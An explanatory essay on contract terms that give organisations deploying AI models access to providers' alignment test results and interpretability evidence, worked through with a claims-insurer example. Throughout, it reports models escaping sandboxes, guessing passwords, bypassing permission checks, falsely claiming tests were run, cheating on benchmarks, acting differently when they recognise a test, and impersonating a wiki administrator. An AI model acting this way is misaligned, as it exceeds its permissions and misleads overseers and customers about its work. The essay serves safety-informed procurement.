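# Contract terms for disclosing alignment findings and interpretability evidence to organisations that deploy AI models

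## Providers, deployers and the contracts between them

Contract terms for disclosing alignment findings set out what an organisation is told about the behaviour of an AI model it obtains from another company. They cover which test results and other evidence it receives, when, in what form, and what it can do if the seller withholds them or reports them inaccurately. These terms may come from the seller's standard contract, from negotiation, or from rules that governments impose on their own purchases or on the whole market. They matter because the company that trains a model learns things about it that a customer cannot easily find out.

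The provider is the company that trains a model and offers it to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own operations or services, such as a bank. There is often an intermediary between them: a cloud platform, a reseller, or an integrator that builds the model into other software. The EU's AI Act also uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", but usage varies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the intermediary the "deployer" and the organisation that finally uses the model the "user".

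The supply chain is a network, and one company can have several roles in it. OpenAI trains models and also runs its own chatbot, and some cloud companies sell other firms' models beside their own. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces a network of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents about 36 large model providers. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents leave out private deals. Anyone who studies the contracts faces the same gap, because a provider's standard terms are on its website, but an agreement it negotiates with a large bank is normally confidential.

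### Three ways to obtain a model

The most direct way to get access to a model is a contract with the provider for use of its API, an interface through which the customer's software sends requests to a model on machines that the provider owns or rents. The model stays on those machines, and the customer sees only the requests it sends and the responses it receives. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the agreement takes effect when the customer first consents electronically or first uses the service, whichever comes earlier. An engineer with authority to bind the company can therefore accept the terms before the purchasing department has reviewed them.

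A customer who buys through a cloud platform or reseller may not have a contract with the company that trained the model. On Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS for using many companies' models, the seller varies by model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic itself sells its Claude models there, and the customer agrees to Anthropic's terms. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the customer's contract is with AWS, which sells them under the licences attached to each model.

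Microsoft's *Model specific terms* make the developer Black Forest Labs a "third-party beneficiary" of the extra terms for its models, so it can enforce them against customers who get the models through Microsoft. This status does not give those customers a matching claim against Black Forest Labs.

Many deployers never choose a model, because they buy a finished product that a software firm built on another company's model. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's note *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* (2026) warns that such a vendor may warrant its own tool but not the underlying model, and that the customer's audit rights often do not extend to the model's provider. Large companies also depend on outside models. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* cites a January 2026 joint statement in which Apple and Google described a multi-year arrangement of this kind. According to the post,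 this dependence changes what a company can promise its customers and what it can test before launch, and the model's behaviour can shift without any obvious sign of what changed.

Finally, a deployer can download a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. The Qwen models are also available this way. The deployer then runs the model on its own machines, can examine the model's internal computations, and decides when to change version. However, it usually has a licence rather than a service contract, and there may be no one obliged to tell it how the model behaved in testing.

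### What the provider knows

Here, alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intended. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it gave deceiving users and helping them misuse the model as examples of misaligned behaviour. An alignment finding is any result relevant to such behaviour, for example that a model cheats on tasks or exceeds its permissions.

Providers look for misalignment in several ways, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, shows. (A system card is the document a provider publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.) Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company. It reviewed material from training for signs of cheating and lying. It also ran an automated behavioural audit. In such audits, one AI model typically leads the model under test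 through simulated situations and another grades the transcripts. Finally, it carried out white-box analyses, which yield interpretability evidence because they examine the model's internal computations as well as its answers. The monitoring caught cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It also caught very rare cases in which the model launched subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model).

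A deployer could repeat only part of this work. It can test the model's behaviour, as customers with early access to Fable 5 did, but it cannot see the training data, the "snapshots" that the provider saves during training, or the "helpful-only" version that Anthropic keeps without safeguards. Outside evaluators see some of these versions. During external testing, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Still, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

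Access to a model's internals can change what a finding means. Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Mythos 5, found occasional reckless or destructive actions in the service of a user's goals. Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware, while it took these actions, that they were transgressive. If a model wrongly deletes a file, a deployer that sees only the outputs cannot tell whether the model misread its instructions or registered that it was crossing a line. Clearer instructions might fix a misreading, but they would probably do less in the second case.

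The provider, in turn, lacks knowledge of how customers use the model. Reed and colleagues write that developers know the limitations and known failure modes but not the eventual use, while the organisation at the end of the chain understands the use but may not know the failure modes. A cloud platform can widen this gap. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology behind Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms gives Anthropic no access to customers' inputs and outputs, except for certain designated models, whose traffic Anthropic may keep and review for safety.

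Reed and colleagues offer three explanations of why knowledge of a risk may not reach companies further down the supply chain. A company may withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or may not know that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the way several companies' components interact, and become apparent only in use. A duty to disclose directly addresses only the first problem, since a provider cannot disclose a finding it has not made. Buyers therefore have reason to negotiate for testing and notice of later discoveries as well as for documents.

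### The parts of a contract

Sellers offer the same published standard terms to everyone, while negotiated terms are those a particular buyer has bargained for. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for procurement teams, a buyer of an off-the-shelf product can check the vendor's standard terms against its own requirements and note the gaps, while a buyer of a customised product has the chance to write those requirements into the contract.

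A purchase usually involves several documents, and an order-of-precedence clause determines which one prevails if they conflict. For example, Anthropic's service-specific terms override its general terms for the services they cover. A buyer who has negotiated a disclosure promise in a side letter should check where that letter ranks.

A representation is a statement of fact, made in or before the contract, for which the maker can be liable if it is false. A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true or will stay true, and the usual remedy for breach is money. Drafters often combine the two. In the August 2025 terms for Claude on Bedrock, which AWS reproduces, each party "represents and warrants" that it is authorised to make the agreement. A provider could use the same wording about the completeness of its test results.

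A covenant is a promise about future conduct, such as Anthropic's promise in those terms not to train models on customers' content. A promise to report new alignment findings within ten days would also be a covenant. A condition is an event on which another duty depends. Under the Bedrock terms, each side must defend the other against certain lawsuits, but that duty ends if the party facing the claim fails to give prompt notice and the failure materially harms the defence. English lawyers also use "condition" for a term so important that its breach lets the other side end the contract.

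A confidentiality clause restricts what each side may do with information that the other shares in confidence. It can make disclosure easier, because a provider will more readily share an unpublished result with a recipient who is barred from repeating it. It also limits who else can see the result. The Bedrock terms allow the recipient to share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it, except where the law compels disclosure.

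A liability cap is the most that one side can recover from the other. In the same terms, the cap equals the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The terms also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, but the duty to defend lawsuits falls outside the cap. A customer that had paid $300,000 over that period and lost $4 million through the model's errors could recover at most $300,000.

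### An insurer that wants a claims agent

Suppose a home insurer wants an AI agent to settle claims. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. This one would read the claim, the photographs and the policy, decide what the insurer owes, and pay anything under $5,000 without a human's approval. Companies are already building AI systems for claims work. In September 2026, CLARA Analytics launched what it called "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims, according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026). Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026) reported that the insurer Hippo designed its own AI claims workflow to handle 30 to 35% more claims with its current staff.

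The insurer gets the model through a cloud platform, where the provider sells it under the provider's own terms, and hires an integrator to connect it to the insurer's claims system. The insurer therefore has three agreements, one each with the platform, the provider and the integrator, and none of these companies can answer all of its questions.

| What the insurer would want to know | Whom it could ask |
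|---|---|
| Has the model exceeded its permissions in tests, or reported checks that it never made? | The provider |
| Does it behave differently when it recognises a test? | The provider |
| Which version of the model is running, and who decides when it changes? | The platform and the provider |
| What instructions, tools and payment limits does the agent work with? | The integrator |
| Can a claimant steer the agent with instructions hidden in an uploaded document? | The provider for the model alone, the integrator for the finished agent |
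| How does the agent handle this insurer's own claims? | Nobody yet; the insurer has to test it |

When asked about the model, the integrator may reply that it does not know the answers either. Loeb & Loeb suggest that, as a fallback, the integrator commit to passing on whatever reports and attestations the provider makes available.

### How a purchase runs

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office that binds most US federal agencies, sets out, in order, the stages of buying AI. A private insurer can buy software in whatever sequence of steps it likes, but the memorandum's stages correspond fairly well to what a careful company does.

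The buyer starts with market research, reading the system cards and asking for demonstrations. Where practicable, agencies should ask for demonstrations in scenarios close to the real operating environment. Sellers know that the buyer can still withdraw at almost no cost.

The buyer next sends the candidates written questions, in a questionnaire or a formal tender. OMB requires agencies to tell vendors at this stage what documentation they will have to supply for high-impact uses, which include decisions that significantly affect a person's access to insurance. The insurer is not subject to such a rule but can do the same. Written answers are more useful than a salesperson's assurances because they may later count as representations, depending on the terms of the final contract.

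A buyer can try the system in a small pilot. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves, which should resemble the data in actual use and be inaccessible to the vendor. The insurer could run the agent on 500 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. That would expose common errors but not necessarily rare ones. If each claim takes 20 completions, the pilot produces 10,000. A fault with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring in each completion has about a 37% chance of never appearing in the pilot. At 100,000 claims a year, the same fault would appear about 200 times. The provider may already know about it because it sees far more traffic.

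A buyer can make its purchase depend on a disclosure duty only until it signs the contract. After that, it can demand what the contract provides and ask for anything else, but the vendor need not agree. OMB therefore puts many terms in the contract itself, including the agency's ability to evaluate the system regularly, and asks agencies to consider requiring notice before the vendor adds new AI features.

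A buyer regains bargaining power at renewal, and the memorandum covers options to renew that agencies exercise from the autumn of 2025 onward, even on older contracts. An insurer on standard terms may have no renewal date. The Bedrock terms for Claude run until one side ends them, and Anthropic can change them on 30 days' notice. The insurer can leave at any time, but if it wants a regular occasion to ask what the provider has learned since signature, it has to negotiate one or schedule its own.

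## What counts as alignment-relevant disclosure

A buyer must define what the provider has to report. "Safety information" is too loose, because a provider could satisfy it with a privacy policy. A workable definition covers alignment findings and evidence about the tests that produced them. Otherwise, a provider could truthfully report a low rate of cheating without disclosing that the model recognised most of the tests as tests, which would make the rate much less meaningful.

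Evidence that meets this definition comes in five kinds: behavioural test results, readable reasoning traces, facts about training, known limits of the tests, and interpretability evidence.

### Results, reasoning, training and limits

A behavioural test result records how often a model did something and under what conditions. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which included tests of the model using a computer through its graphical interface. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of that card, the model cheated in 3.8% of cases when its prompt discouraged cheating, compared with 31.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt is part of the result, so a deployer whose integrator leaves out such an instruction cannot rely on the 3.8% figure.

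Many models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can show that a model decided to skip a check, which the answer alone might hide. Anthropic gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning for testing before release. A trace's usefulness depends on whether people can read it and whether it is complete. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic described the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 as denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 could control the contents of its reasoning more reliably than earlier models, which makes it easier for the model to leave something out.

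Facts about training matter when they explain or predict a model's conduct. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic reported that some computer-use training exercises had rewarded the model for guessing credentials, such as passwords, and that it had come to do so outside those exercises too. The company then audited all its computer-use exercises and found that about half either rewarded cheating or allowed it. It withdrew those exercises from future training runs until it could improve them, but Mythos 5.1 had already learned from them. A deployer that knew this could check whether its own agent tries passwords that nobody gave it.

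Providers also know where their tests are weak. The same system card lists seven blind spots in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, including very long tasks, scenarios with several agents, and tasks that are impossible to complete. The last is a serious omission for deployers, because a working agent will sometimes receive a request it cannot fulfil, and that is when it has most reason to pretend it has succeeded. Even a careful document can overstate how much was tested. Three days after publishing an assessment of the risks from Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered only one key component of its monitoring system.

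### What interpretability evidence can show

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step until it produces the next word. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that accompany a concept, such as "this is a test". They can then check whether the pattern appears when the model writes nothing about the concept, or suppress the pattern and see whether the model behaves differently. Suppression gives stronger evidence, because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

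Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in this way before releasing it in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the method and its gaps. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10 for several internal states. One of these was evaluation awareness, which means that the model recognises a test, whether or not its output mentions this. A score of 1 meant that the tools detected no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 meant that the signs were weak or that the awareness was unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked the awareness to a specific choice.

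Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5).

The model may have recognised a test in well over 43% of transcripts, since a score below 6 can also indicate awareness. The figure also doesn't measure how awareness affected the model's behaviour. A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might cheat more freely because it expects no real consequences. The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. Suppressing the relevant pattern is one way to estimate the effect, and Anthropic included experiments of this type in its system card for Mythos 5.

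This evidence can reveal a state that the model never puts into words, and it lets a buyer compare versions when the provider uses the same measure for each. Here the comparison suggests that a buyer should discount the test results for Mythos 5.2 somewhat more than those for its predecessors. The evidence does not show how often the model will misbehave in the buyer's product. It also cannot prove that something is absent, because a score of 1 means only that the tools found nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. A buyer without access to the model's activations or weights also has to take the readings on trust.

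### The sandbox figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

The most reassuring result from the same release concerns sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a model away from other systems. Anthropic weakened a sandbox to see whether the model would exploit the openings. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) specifies that the improvement came in controlled tests.

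Anthropic created the opportunities on purpose, so 3.1% is the rate at which the model takes an opportunity once it has one. The number of incidents in a deployer's product also depends on how often opportunities arise. An agent that performs 100,000 tasks a year, with a stray password within reach in 2% of them, would have 2,000 opportunities and, at 3.1%, take about 62. If the deployer's engineers reduce the opportunities to one task in 10,000, the expected number of incidents falls below one a year. The rate may also combine acts of very different severity, since reading a harmless file and using an administrator's password could each count as one case.

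A percentage alone does not show the number of trials either. One case in 32 scenarios and 31 cases in 1,000 both come to 3.1%. In the smaller test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 16%; in the larger one, it would probably be between 2% and 4.5%. Even a modest test could establish a fall as large as the one from 39%, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is almost certainly too small to mean anything. Anthropic would need more than 100,000 independent scenarios for each model to reliably detect a real difference of that size.

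Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, as Pogorelec reported. In the extreme case where the model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and it was suspicious in half of the scenarios, an overall rate of 3.1% would imply 6.2% in the other half. If it was suspicious in nine out of ten, the rate in the remaining tenth would be 31%, not far below that of Mythos 5.

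There is some evidence that suspicion changes the model's conduct. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, using a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to the start of the prompt, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, reduced the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that contained accidental flaws and no planted trap. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days, measured the line's effect on one honeypot, and chose that line because it had looked the most telling in earlier work.

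Most of the improvement since Mythos 5 is probably real. Opus 5.5 has almost the same sandbox rate as Mythos 5.2, even though its awareness affected fewer of its choices, so heightened suspicion is not needed to explain a rate near 3%. But a deployer would be unwise to assume a 3.1% rate for its own agent.

An overall risk rating is not enough disclosure for a deployer. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 as low, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). But in Anthropic's system cards, this rating concerns catastrophic harm, so even an accurate rating gives a deployer very little information about whether an agent will use someone else's password to finish a job.

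### Privacy, security, copyright, bias and capability

Contracts more often have clauses on these five subjects than on alignment, and a provider may answer a request for alignment findings with documents about them. Separating them from alignment is useful, but the boundary is inexact. The Mythos 5 system card has separate chapters on alignment, cybersecurity, attacks on agents, harmful requests and bias, and capabilities. Yet some of the findings most relevant to a deployer are in a part about automating AI research. In it, Anthropic reports that the model claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not, and that it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. A clause entitling the buyer to "the alignment assessment" would not cover either finding.

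Privacy terms mainly govern how the provider handles the customer's data, whereas an alignment finding concerns what the model does with data on its own initiative, such as opening files its task did not require. The two overlap when a model acting this way exposes personal information.

Security disclosure is the category closest to alignment disclosure. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. In a sandbox escape of the sort Anthropic tested, the model exceeds its limits to complete a legitimate task, with no outsider involved. The deployer's logs may look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ because filtering hostile inputs does not stop a model from breaking rules on behalf of its own user. A security questionnaire that covers only attackers therefore leaves out the second case.

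Copyright clauses cover the provider's right to use its training material and who pays if an author sues. They overlap with alignment disclosure only in that both may require information about training, and a list of the books in the training data would not show a deployer which behaviour the training rewarded. Bias testing checks whether a model treats groups of people differently. Unequal treatment is a bias problem whatever caused it, and it is also an alignment finding if, for example, the model gives a false reason for its decision.

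Capability documentation shows what a model can do, usually as benchmark scores, which the model's misconduct can distort. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that on a test of finding obscure information on the web, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A buyer who reads only the score will overrate the model's ability to search and will not learn that it takes shortcuts on its own initiative.

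### Hard cases

The provider may have seen a behaviour only in a version it never released. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Further training might have removed the behaviour or left it intact. A practical rule is to count a finding about an earlier version if the provider would consider it when judging the released one. Incidents like these would qualify, because Anthropic cited recent disclosures about its models' conduct in cybersecurity evaluations when it raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1.

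Favourable results can come from early versions too. METR (2026) used an early snapshot to assess how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research, and its observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before release. The disclosure should state whether anyone has repeated the test on the version that customers receive.

A null result also counts if it comes with the size and method of the search. After discovering the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is a good sign, but it is weaker evidence about incidents that left no such traces for the first pass to detect. An earlier search of roughly 141,000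 transcripts had missed the January incident because it overlooked a whole set of transcripts with internet access. In ordinary tests, as a rough rule, a behaviour that never appears in 300 independent trials could still have a true rate of about 1%, and it takes 3,000 clean trials to lower that ceiling to 0.1%.

A researcher's unconfirmed suspicions are harder to classify. If a contract required providers to pass on every hunch, customers would receive a lot of noise, and researchers might stop writing their hunches down. If it covered only confirmed findings, a provider could delay disclosure by postponing confirmation. A contract could reasonably cover any observation that someone else could repeat, even if nobody yet knows what it means. The honeypot experiment would qualify. Its author called the work very tentative and had described Fable 5.2 as paranoid in the original title. After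 another researcher commented, the author dropped that title but kept the measured rates in the post. A provider could likewise report an observation separately from its interpretation and state how confident it is in each.

Findings that would help attackers still count, but the provider can usually report the result without explaining how to reproduce it. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards) in Fable 5.1, and that one outside firm had spent 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. These statements don't help an attacker. If the firm had succeeded, a deployer would also have needed to know what sort of input causes the failure, how often it works, and how to block it. The provider could keep the exact wording of the attack to itself, or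 share it with a few named people under a confidentiality clause.

### What a useful disclosure contains

At a minimum, a useful disclosure includes the model version and configuration, the method, the number of trials, the result, what the provider has done about the problem, and what the provider did not test.

Configuration needs care because one model name can cover several arrangements. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one model with different safeguards and access rules. Pogorelec explained that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic supplies a response from another model, using the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A customer can therefore pay for one model and receive an answer from another. With Fable 5, this switch was automatic in Anthropic's own apps but not, by default, in the API. The switch can affect test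 results. In Anthropic's browser tests of Fable 5.1, 21 of the 29 successful attacks succeeded against a substitute model.

The description of the method should include who ran the test and who could change the text, so that readers can judge how independent the evaluation was. For example, METR drafted its summary for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could then review and edit it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but that it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

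Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) contains enough information to fill in every item for one finding. It concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which a model exceeded the limits of the exercise.

| Item | The AISI finding |
|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Configuration | Internet access on; the cybersecurity safeguards of general-release models off |
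| Method | An exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network |
| Number of trials | 43 runs |
| Result | In 9 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations |
| Mitigation | AISI no longer switches on internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests |
| Outside the test | The same exercise with safeguards on; any customer's product |

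With 43 runs, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be between about 10% and 35%. The mitigation in the table changes AISI's test but not the model, so a deployer would still need to ask Anthropic what it had changed in the model and whether anyone had rerun the exercise afterwards.

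## Why the information is needed before deployment

The case for obtaining alignment findings before deployment rests on four premises:

1. The provider knows things about the model that the deployer cannot cheaply discover.
2. Some of this information would change the deployer's decisions.
3. The information is worth less to the deployer after it has signed the contract.
4. A contract can secure the information where publication does not.

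If all of these claims hold, a deployer should negotiate for disclosure before it commits to a purchase. How well each claim holds varies between purchases, and the claim about contracts is the least certain.

### What testing can reveal

The provider's advantage is easiest to measure for rare failures. Suppose the home insurer tests its claims agent on n independent claims and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The insurer can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, it needs about 30,000 claims without a failure. An agent with that failure rate would still fail about 100 times in a million claims.

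Thirty thousand is an optimistic figure because it assumes that no trial fails. A model ten times as reliable as the insurer requires, failing once in 100,000 claims, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. After a single failure, the insurer would need about 47,000 trials to support the same conclusion. The trials must also be independent, so running 500 old claims sixty times each would not be enough. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, the insurer would need twice as many trials, or 60,000.

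Reviewing 30,000 claim results at ten minutes each takes 5,000 hours, which costs $250,000 at $50 an hour. An AI reviewer would be cheaper, but it can miss problems. UK AISI used one to detect cheating in its own evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds for that reason. A large insurer could afford the review once, but it would have to repeat the work for each new version of the model. Every other customer would also be paying for much the same tests, which the provider can run once for everybody.

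Common misconduct takes far fewer trials to find than rare misconduct. If a model cheats on 14% of tasks, 30 trials have a 99% chance of including at least one instance of cheating, and a pilot on the insurer's own claims may be more informative than any document. But to recognise the cheating, the insurer has to examine how the model got its results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Only 26.1% of attempts were honest successes, and a buyer who only counted passes would have missed the cheating. Earlier audits cited in the paper found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs, so even specialists can miss most of it.

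The difficulty of the test also matters. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four companies multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A pilot made up of routine claims could therefore make an agent look safer than it will be on disputed ones.

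Some facts about a model's behaviour will not show up in any test a customer runs. Around the start of September 2026, the public learned that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. Some of their edits imitated the name of the site's administrator. A pilot at an insurance company would not have uncovered the incident, but OpenAI had apparently known about it for many months, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026).

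### When the information would change a decision

Suppose the insurer worries about one harmful trait, a tendency to report checks that the model never made. The agent is worth $1 million to the insurer over the life of the contract if the model lacks the trait, but the insurer loses $7 million in wrong payments and reopened claims if the model has it. The insurer puts the probability of the trait at 10%.

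| When the insurer learns whether the model has the trait | Result without the trait (90%) | Result with the trait (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, and it deploys blind | +$1 million | −$7 million | $0.2 million |
| Before signing | +$1 million | $0 (it does not buy) | $0.9 million |
| After signing, when leaving costs $4 million | +$1 million | −$4 million | $0.5 million |

Disclosure before deployment is worth $0.7 million to the insurer, the difference between $0.9 million and $0.2 million. The insurer should give up no more than that to get it, whether through a higher price or through concessions elsewhere in the contract.

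These figures depend on some strong assumptions. The insurer cares only about the average outcome, the disclosure is free and correct, the trait is either present or absent, and rejecting the model brings neither gain nor loss. Even when the insurer discovers the trait late, it does so before the trait has done any harm.

The value of disclosure depends heavily on the probability that the model has the trait. At 2%, deploying without disclosure is worth $0.84 million, and prior disclosure adds only $0.14 million. Above 12.5%, deploying without disclosure loses money on average, so an uninformed insurer should refuse the model. At 20%, disclosure would be worth $0.8 million, because the insurer could deploy the model whenever it was free of the trait instead of always refusing it. A provider with a sound model would then gain a sale by disclosing, although other incentives discourage disclosure.

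The example also leaves out the most common response to bad news, which is to deploy the model with more precautions. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the agents' environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents were no less successful. Instructions are less dependable. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat, listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. A provider that has tried such measures on its own model could tell the deployer which ones work.

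An experiment with individuals suggests that disclosure changes choices. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave participants a pool of ten AI systems, some of them poor, and let them delegate decisions such as whether a hotel review was deceptive. Participants who could see each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, avoided poor systems at high rates. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of poor systems. Seeing accuracy changed which system people picked, but not how often they delegated. With full disclosure of both measures, however, participants delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. A company might similarly reject a good model because its provider disclosed small faults.

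### Whether deployers use safety documents

Information can affect a decision only if someone at the deployer reads and understands it, and there is little evidence on whether that happens. The closest study looks at American local governments, and at forms describing finished products rather than system cards. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public employees about the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open questions for vendors written by the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. They also scored 39 completed FactSheets. Of these, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset.

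Officials wanted different things from the form. One routinely asked about training data, while another did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem. Agencies often relied on general security and quality certificates instead of evidence about the product. The form was most useful for starting a conversation in which officials could ask the vendor more questions. The study cannot show whether buyers would ignore good evidence, because these buyers seldom received any.

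Other evidence is indirect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no meaningful relationship between the depth of models' documentation and their popularity, with depth accounting for less than 1% of the variation. The link would probably be stronger if many users chose models for their safety documentation. But popularity counts include hobbyists as well as companies, and a company can read a card carefully and still choose a model for other reasons. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), the parts of popular model cards most associated with success were those that help people understand, try and cite the model. Twelve of the 18 cards sampled also had sections on intended use, limits or risks.

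Surveys of companies show that buyers are becoming more careful about AI, though not about alignment in particular. The World Economic Forum found that 64% of organisations assessed the security of their AI tools in 2026, up from 37% a year earlier. A survey of 1,169 business decision-makers by the software review site G2, reported by Supply Chain Dive, found that most companies had set stricter requirements for AI software than for other technology. A company could do either of these things without reading a system card.

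One fair objection to disclosure is that many deployers lack the skill to use the information. Some of the public employees and vendors whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed acknowledged this, and *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about public agencies that buy from large technology firms. However, much of the evidence needs no special training once someone has put it into plain words. An operations manager need not understand a model's internal computations to see why an agent that guesses passwords should not have access to a shared drive.

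Better presentation can make test records easier for non-specialists to understand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a format that gives specialists and other readers different views of the same records. For example, technical readers see a warning about reproducibility, while other readers see a plain explanation that nobody documented how the model was prompted. One person who tried the format called the time it saved "huge". But a summary can leave out detail that a deployer needs. In the user study for *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a compliance expert found a brief risk card helpful but wanted more guidance on complex aspects of the system. A deployer should therefore ask for both a summary and the full results, which it can give to an outside expert. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), Lauren Kornutick of the research firm Gartner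 recommended that companies make an independent assessment part of their procurement.

### The cost of learning late

In the insurer's example, learning about the trait late is still better than never learning about it, because leaving costs $4 million and staying would lose $7 million. The size of the benefit depends on the cost of leaving. If that cost were $0.5 million, late disclosure would give an expected value of $0.85 million, almost as much as early disclosure. If it were $7 million or more, the insurer would gain nothing by leaving, so the late information would have no value for this decision.

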